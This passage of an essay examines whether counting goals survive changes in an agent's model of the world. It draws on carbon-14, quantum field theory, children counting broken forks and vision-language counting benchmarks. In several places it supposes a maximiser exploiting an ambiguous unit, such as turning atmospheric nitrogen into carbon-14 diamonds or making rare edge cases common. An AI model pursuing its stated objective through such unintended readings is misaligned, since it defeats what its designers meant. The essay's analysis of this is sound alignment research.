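A commenter on the article thinks the difficulty comes from writing a model of the world by hand and defining diamond inside it. The commenter argues that an agent that had learned from its perceptions what "diamond" refers to could use the same method to find diamonds under a new theory. People did roughly this when physicists discovered the nucleus, and jewellers could still identify their diamonds afterwards, so the point is a strong one about ordinary diamonds.

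The harder cases are those that the old theory couldn't describe. Carbon-14 has six protons, like all carbon, but two more neutrons than the common form, carbon-12. It is heavier but forms the same chemical bonds. Someone who knows about neutrons can make it count towards the amount of diamond by writing "any number of neutrons" into the definition. Someone whose theory had only one kind of carbon atom and no neutrons couldn't have chosen to include or exclude carbon-14.

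De Blanc's procedure would give a mixed result. Carbon-14 forms bonds as carbon did in the old theory, which favours mapping it to carbon. But it also decays into nitrogen, with a half-life of about 5,700 years, and in the old theory atoms never changed from one kind to another. Chemists count carbon-14 as carbon, but a diamond maximiser need not use their classification.

Whether carbon-14 counts hardly matters for natural diamonds, which contain almost none. It could matter a great deal for a diamond maximiser, because bombarding nitrogen with neutrons turns some of it into carbon-14. If carbon-14 counts, the machine has a reason to make diamonds from the nitrogen in the air, although their carbon-14 would decay back into nitrogen over thousands of years.

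Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. We may know all the facts about a chimpanzee's brain and abilities and still have to decide how much to care about it. If we redefined "person" in terms of parts of the brain, we would be making that decision, perhaps without noticing. Similarly, if we redefine "carbon" in terms of protons, we decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. This supports a limited form of the instability claim. Counts in the old unit stay the same for everything the old theory described correctly, but the old unit doesn't settle how to count some things that we learn about from the new theory.

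### Changes of granularity

Some changes of theory are much easier to survive than others. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, argues that researchers have treated several different problems as one. The thesis makes a separate class of changes in granularity, where a new model describes the same environment in more or less detail. For example, we can describe water as a collection of molecules or as a collection of hydrogen and oxygen atoms. Pärnpuu divides this class into three, in order of difficulty:

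| Type of change | Example in the thesis | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction | Heat and the motion of molecules | A bridge law, which says that something is an old F exactly when it is a new G |
| Multiple realizability | Pain, which can come with different brain states | More evidence, and sometimes an understanding of both theories |
| Incommensurability | Mass in Newton's theory and in Einstein's | An understanding of both theories |

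The discovery that tokens are pairs is a simple reduction, with "a token is a bound pair" as the bridge law. The carbon case is closer to multiple realizability, because one old kind turns out to include several new ones. In the third type, the new theory replaces the old concepts, and no logical rule connects them to the new ones. Pärnpuu takes this idea from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend and considers it the hardest version of the problem.

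The thesis distinguishes changes of context from changes of granularity. An agent might learn that its environment is far larger than it thought without learning anything new about what things are made of. If a paperclip maximiser discovers another planet full of paperclips, its domain grows and its count goes up, but it doesn't need a new unit.

Pärnpuu leaves open whether one method might eventually solve all the cases in the classification, and recommends starting with the easy ones. This is reasonable advice for researchers but less helpful to an agent, which would have to work out which type of change it was facing before it could choose a method. Even a bridge law can involve a choice that the evidence doesn't yet settle. For example, "a token is a bound pair" and "a token is whatever fills a slot" fit the evidence equally well as long as no bond has broken.

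### Numbers of quanta

Two observers can also use the same physical theory to describe the same region and disagree about how many particles are in it. In quantum field theory, the basic things are fields, such as the electromagnetic field. A field can vibrate in many patterns, called modes, and in the simplest cases each mode gains energy in equal steps, called quanta. A photon is a quantum of the electromagnetic field. The vacuum is the state with no quanta in any mode.

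To define quanta, a physicist has to separate vibrations of positive frequency from those of negative frequency. As Nikolić, in *Quantum mechanics*, explains, frequency depends on time, and relativity allows more than one choice of time. Inertial observers, who move at a constant velocity, all make the same separation and so agree about the vacuum. A uniformly accelerating observer makes a different one. For this observer, the inertial observers' vacuum contains quanta, and the mean number in a mode of frequency f is:

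**mean number = 1 / (e^(2πf/a) − 1)**

Here a is the acceleration, and the formula uses natural units, which set the speed of light and some other constants to 1. When f = a/(2π), the mean is 1/(e − 1), or about 0.58. It is about 9.5 at a tenth of that frequency and about 0.16 at twice that frequency. An inertial observer assigns a mean of zero to every mode.

The mean of 0.58 is an average of whole-number particle counts. These counts follow the same distribution as those for heat radiation, so an ideal measurement of this mode would find no quanta about 63% of the time, one about 23%, and two or more about 14%.

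Physicists call this the Unruh effect. Nikolić notes that no experiment had confirmed it when he wrote. Crispino, Higuchi and Matsas (2007), in *The Unruh effect and its applications*, reply in effect that it needs no more confirmation than free quantum field theory does, because it follows from the definitions.

Clifton and Halvorson, in *Are Rindler Quanta Real?*, consider the total number of Rindler quanta, the kind an accelerating observer defines, instead of the number in one mode. They prove that for any finite number n, the probability that the inertial vacuum contains n or fewer Rindler quanta is zero. A rough calculation suggests why. If each of ten independent modes has a 63% chance of being empty, the chance that all ten are empty is about 1%. The chance that only a few quanta are present falls toward zero as we include more of the infinitely many modes. An ideal device that tests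 whether there are more than n quanta would always give a positive result, though no detector would display "infinity".

This result undermines a proposal by the philosopher Paul Teller, who hoped to keep a single number of particles for all observers. Teller held that the inertial vacuum has no definite number of Rindler quanta, only a tendency to produce various numbers when an accelerating detector interacts with it. The number of *actual* quanta would then be zero for both observers. Clifton and Halvorson accept that the number in a given mode is indefinite. But if there are certainly more than a million Rindler quanta in total, it is hard to maintain that none is actual.

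The rival view they discuss at most length comes from Aristidis Arageorgis and colleagues, who argue that the two descriptions belong to incommensurable theories. An accelerating physicist who tries to count the Rindler quanta in the inertial vacuum finds that the number is infinite or, more properly, undefined. Arageorgis and colleagues think a disagreement this deep means the two physicists don't share a concept of a particle.

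Clifton and Halvorson reply that deriving the answer "infinitely many" requires using one physicist's state to make predictions about the other's quanta, which requires some common language. The two descriptions share an underlying algebra of field quantities. Clifton and Halvorson compare them to position and momentum, which are complementary in quantum mechanics. If a particle has an exact position, the probability that its momentum lies in any given finite range is zero. Similarly, if a field has a definite finite number of inertial quanta, the probability of any finite number of Rindler quanta is zero.

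Their reply refutes the claim that the two physicists can't understand each other, but it doesn't restore a single count. They conclude that both descriptions are necessary and that neither is uniquely correct. A goal of maximising the number of quanta would therefore have to specify which kind, as Frege would have expected. But quanta differ from Frege's playing cards, because a pile can be exactly one pack and exactly 52 cards at the same time, while a field can't have a definite finite number of both kinds of quanta.

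The instability claim looks right for quanta, because in some worlds even someone who wrote the goal carefully would have no natural unit to specify. In flat spacetime, they could choose inertial quanta. Arageorgis gives some reasons for preferring these, such as the fact that the Rindler description doesn't cover the whole of flat spacetime. But gravity curves spacetime in our universe, and Crispino and colleagues explain that in a curved spacetime without suitable symmetries, there is no reason to expect a preferred vacuum or a useful concept of particles.

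### Paperclips on a rocket

This makes little difference to the number of paperclips, because observers who disagree about quanta still have to agree about what happens. Crispino and colleagues illustrate this with a proton, which is stable at constant velocity but can turn into a neutron if accelerated hard enough. For an inertial observer, the proton emits a positron and a neutrino as it changes. For an observer accelerating alongside it, the proton can change by absorbing an electron from a warm bath of Rindler quanta. The two observers describe the process differently, but they calculate the same average lifetime and agree about whether the proton has become a neutron, just as they would agree about whether a piece of wire has a double loop.

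The effect is also tiny at ordinary accelerations. In natural units the temperature of the bath is a/(2π), which *Black Hole Information and Thermodynamics* (2018) describes as typically very low. For a rocket accelerating at the rate a stone falls on Earth, it is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Raising it to one degree would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times that acceleration, and the acceleration would destroy any paperclips on board long before the bath could warm them.

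People count paperclips by their shape and by where one piece of metal ends and the next begins, and neither depends on how many quanta an observer assigns to the space around them. The count could change only if someone defined a paperclip by its exact number of particles, or if a machine made objects so small that it was unclear whether they had a shape. New physics is therefore unlikely to affect a goal defined in terms of wires and loops. But a machine that represents the world only as quantum fields still has to identify the wires and loops before it can count paperclips.

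## Whether people and trained models pick out the same units

A model can learn to identify paperclips from the huge numbers of pictures and sentences it is trained on, without a programmer writing the rule. It may learn our unit along with the word "paperclip", but learning a word doesn't guarantee this. Young children, for example, learn the word "fork" well before they count forks as adults do. If the number of clips in a box is a natural latent, a model that predicts the box as well as we do has the information it needs to count them as we do, but it might not use that information the way we do when someone asks "how many?".

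### The broken fork

In 1990, the psychologists Shipley and Shepperson showed young children a row of forks, four whole and one in two pieces, and asked how many forks there were. Most answered six. Friel (2009), in *That Doesn't Count*, reports that the children were three to six years old and that 73% of them counted every piece in displays like this. The figure was 89% when the two pieces lay apart and 56% when they were lined up.

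These children could see that the pieces belonged together. Some asked why the fork was broken, or said that the two pieces were one fork. The experimenters then told the children that the two pieces made one fork and asked them to count again. The share who counted every piece fell from 67% to 38%, but some children now left out a whole fork, and others counted one twice.

Fletcher and Pine (2009), in *The robustness of preschool children's tendency to count discrete physical objects*, tested whether the task had confused the children. They asked 32 three- and four-year-olds to count sets of five objects, such as toothbrushes, socks or ice creams. None of the children counted six when all five objects were whole, but half did when one was in two pieces. In another version, a teddy bear puppet seemed to break the object by accident, so that the children knew where the pieces came from, and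 47% still counted six. Fletcher and Pine then taught children to count two parts as one. Only eight of them, a third, benefited, and four of those were counting pieces again two or three days later. Yet the error seems to disappear without teaching by about the age of six.

Children also tend to treat pieces as units when nobody asks them for a number. In *Piecing together numerical language*, Brooks, Pogue and Barner (2011) showed children one character with two whole shoes and another with a single shoe cut into three, and asked who had more shoes. Nearly 80% of the answers fitted a count of pieces. But when children were asked what a character with a broken fork had, they used a plural such as "two forks" only a third of the time. They also left out parts that have their own names, so they weren't counting every separate object.

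Young children can also use other units. *How Special are Objects?* found that three-year-olds counted certain holes and parts as well as they counted objects. Friel tested 29 preschoolers and found that some who failed a verbal task about quantities succeeded when they only had to keep track of what went in and out of a box.

### Why children answer six

One explanation is that children apply the word "fork" more loosely than adults, so that each piece is a fork to them. *When and why parts count* tested this by asking children and adults whether the noun applied to a partial object and how many there were in a set that included it. The possible answers to the second question included fractions. Adults often said that the piece wasn't a fork, and they counted it as a half at most. Children often accepted the piece as a fork and counted it as one. But they sometimes counted it as one even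 after saying it wasn't a fork, which a looser use of the word can't explain.

The paper's explanation is that young children can't yet reason about fractions. They may realise that a piece of fork should add something to the total, but the only amount they can add is one. In *Gradability in Count Nouns*, a thesis with a very similar design, Sanchez concludes that looser use of the noun and trouble with fractions could both contribute.

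Adults may also be working out what the speaker wants. *The role of pragmatic context in children's quantification of parts and wholes* describes five experiments on this. Mentioning what the speaker wanted the objects for made both children and adults somewhat less likely to count pieces, but left most of the difference between the two groups unexplained. The difference was largest when a piece lay near the other parts of the same object, which is also when adults are most likely to think of it as a part. Adults seem to reason that someone who wanted the pieces counted would have asked for "pieces of fork".

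The most useful result for anyone training a model is that a child can say that a piece of a fork is not a fork and still count it as one. An engineer who shows a model objects one at a time and asks "is this a paperclip?" tests only its criterion of application, so the model could pass and still count differently from us. It could also be a mistake to infer a different concept from a different count, because a child who answers six may share our idea of a fork and lack only a number for half of one.

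Children come to agree with adults within a few years, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about models. Children have the same kind of brain as adults, use forks every day and talk constantly with people who already count in the adult way.

### How trained models arrive at a number

Tikhonov, Bylinina and Yamshchikov (2024), in *Individuation in Neural Models with and without Visual Grounding*, made an early attempt to find units inside trained models. They gave three models phrases such as "2 apples" and "10 apples", using thousands of nouns, and measured how far apart the phrases were in each model's internal representations. CLIP, which was trained on pictures and text, placed neighbouring numbers close together and separated small numbers more sharply than large ones. People similarly tell two things from three more easily than nine from ten. FastText, which was trained only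 on text, placed any two different numbers far apart. CLIP also ranked kinds of thing, from substances up to people, roughly as linguists and psychologists had proposed.

This suggested that pictures help a model learn which things come in units. But the models only had to represent phrases, not count anything, and the newest dates from 2021.

Later work has concentrated on counting things in images. In *Object Counting Across Modalities*, a survey of this work, Owusu and Sheshappanavar (2026) point out that one traffic scene has different correct counts for "vehicles", "parked cars" and "moving cars". If a model gives the correct count for a different query from the one it was asked, they regard this as a failure of reasoning, not of counting.

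Their survey also shows that systems can produce similar numbers in very different ways. Many programs for counting crowds estimate a density, D, at each point (x, y) of the image and add up the results:

**count = the sum of D(x, y) over the whole image**

The total need not be a whole number, and the program never has to decide where one person stops and the next begins. It measures the crowd, although people call the result a count. Other programs outline each candidate object, remove overlapping outlines, and count those whose confidence score is above a threshold. These programs have an explicit unit, which depends on the threshold and on how they handle overlaps. A language model that looks at a picture and writes "12" may have done neither. Owusu and Sheshappanavar warn that such a model can give a correct number without detecting the objects.

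Even frequent agreement about the number is therefore poor evidence of a shared unit. Xiong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly answered 91% of the questions in one standard counting test and 78% in another.

### Five views of four cats

Most pictures show each cat only once, so a test that uses them can't reveal whether a model counts animals or views of animals. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with 546 real-world images of scenes with mirrors and glass. In one image, cats appear in five places, two of which are reflections. One reflection shows a cat that is also in direct view, and the other shows a cat that isn't, so there are four cats.

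| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| How many views of a cat are there? | 5 |
| How many cats are there? | 4 |
| How many reflections of a cat are there? | 2 |
| How many cats can we see both directly and in reflection? | 1 |

In the formula for a counting goal, the first two questions can both have the five views as their domain. They then differ only in the criterion of identity, which is "same view" for the first and "same cat" for the second.

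Annotators marked every view of the target in each image, recorded whether it was direct, reflected or through glass, and grouped the views that showed the same thing. They then wrote 4,595 questions of the four kinds in the table. Forty models and five people answered all of them. Lu and colleagues measured each error as a share of the correct answer, capped at 100%, so answering "five" when there are four cats is an error of 25%. The table below gives the average errors for the five people and four of the models. The last column gives the share of scenes for which every answer was exactly right.

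| | Views | Things | Type of view | Matching views to things | Every answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.1% | 27.4% | 30.6% | 33.9% | 13.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 20.3% | 32.1% | 28.7% | 43.0% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.9% | 32.4% | 29.7% | 44.7% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9% | 37.7% | 31.0% | 47.8% | 3.4% |

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best overall score. All 40 models made smaller errors about views than about things. A model that counted the views correctly could still get the other questions wrong. For scenes where a model had counted the views exactly, Lu and colleagues combined its accuracy on the other three kinds of question into a score out of 100. The five people averaged 99, Gemini scored 73 and GPT-6 Astra scored 52.

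Lu and colleagues tried two ways of improving Qwen3.8-27B's results. One was to raise the limit on the image's longer side from 512 to 4,096 pixels, which reduced the model's error about views from 28.4% to 19.9% and its error about things from 38.0% to 32.4%. The share of scenes it got entirely right rose only from 5.4% to 7.4%, and had already reached 7.4% by 1,024 pixels.

Asking all the questions about a scene together helped much more. The model got 24.0% of scenes entirely right, more than three times as many as before. Its error about things fell to 26.3%, and its error in matching views to things fell from 44.7% to 33.4%. Its error about views hardly changed, and it did slightly worse on types of view.

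### Seeing badly or counting something else

The gain from asking the questions together suggests that some of the errors didn't come from misperceiving the image, because the model had the same image both times. Putting "how many cats?" next to "how many views of a cat?" may help a model distinguish the two questions. But the questions also contain hints. A question about cats visible both directly and in a mirror suggests that there may be some, and there can't be more cats than views of cats. The model may therefore have had the right unit all along and used the extra questions to correct how it matched views to cats.

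Other results count against the idea that models simply mistake views for things. In 229 of the 651 sets of questions, each thing appears only once, so counting views gives the same answer as counting things. The average error in counting things was about as large in these scenes as in scenes where something appears two or three times, and it rose sharply only when something appeared four or more times. If models counted every view as a separate cat, they should do worse as soon as one cat appears twice. However, Lu and colleagues note that extra views also give a model more evidence, which could hide part of this effect.

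Lu and colleagues' measure of error also ignores direction. If there are four cats, answers of "three" and "five" are both off by 25%, but "five" suggests that the model counted views rather than cats, while "three" suggests that it missed a cat. They accept that a final number can't show which step went wrong, and recommend that future tests also ask models to identify the views and say which ones show the same thing.

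A better experiment would use scenes in which every plausible unit gives a different number. Suppose a picture shows ten paperclips, three of them snapped in two, and a mirror reflects four of the whole ones:

| What the model counts | Answer |
|---|---|
| Views of clips and pieces | 17 |
| Detached objects, whole or broken | 13 |
| Views of whole clips | 11 |
| Clips, with two matching halves as one | 10 |
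| Whole clips | 7 |

If a model's vision is poor, its answers over many such pictures should be scattered, and many will match none of these units. If it uses a different unit from ours, its answers should cluster around the number for that unit. The experimenter can then replace the picture with a written list that identifies every clip, half and reflection. If poor vision was the only problem, the model's count should then match people's, but a model that counts detached objects will still answer 13.

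The experimenter should also ask for the number of "whole clips" and "separate pieces" by name. If a model answers both correctly but still gives 13 for "paperclips", it can count in our unit but doesn't connect that unit with the word "paperclips". Difficulty with fractions is an unlikely explanation, since current models can do arithmetic with halves.

Even a model that passed this test might count stranger objects differently from us, such as clips welded together in pairs. If two rules for counting clips differ on only one picture in 10,000, a model that has learned the wrong one will still match our count on 99.99% of pictures, but a maximiser could make the exceptions common.

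An experimenter who wanted to add welded clips to the test would first have to find out how people count them. *PhysCount* can mark answers right or wrong because people agree about cats in mirrors, but they agree much less about broken mugs. When adults see one girl with a whole mug and another with a broken one, they accept "both girls have a mug" about two times in three, and most adults individually give the same answer nearly every time. If people are just as divided over welded clips, there is no single human unit for a model to learn.
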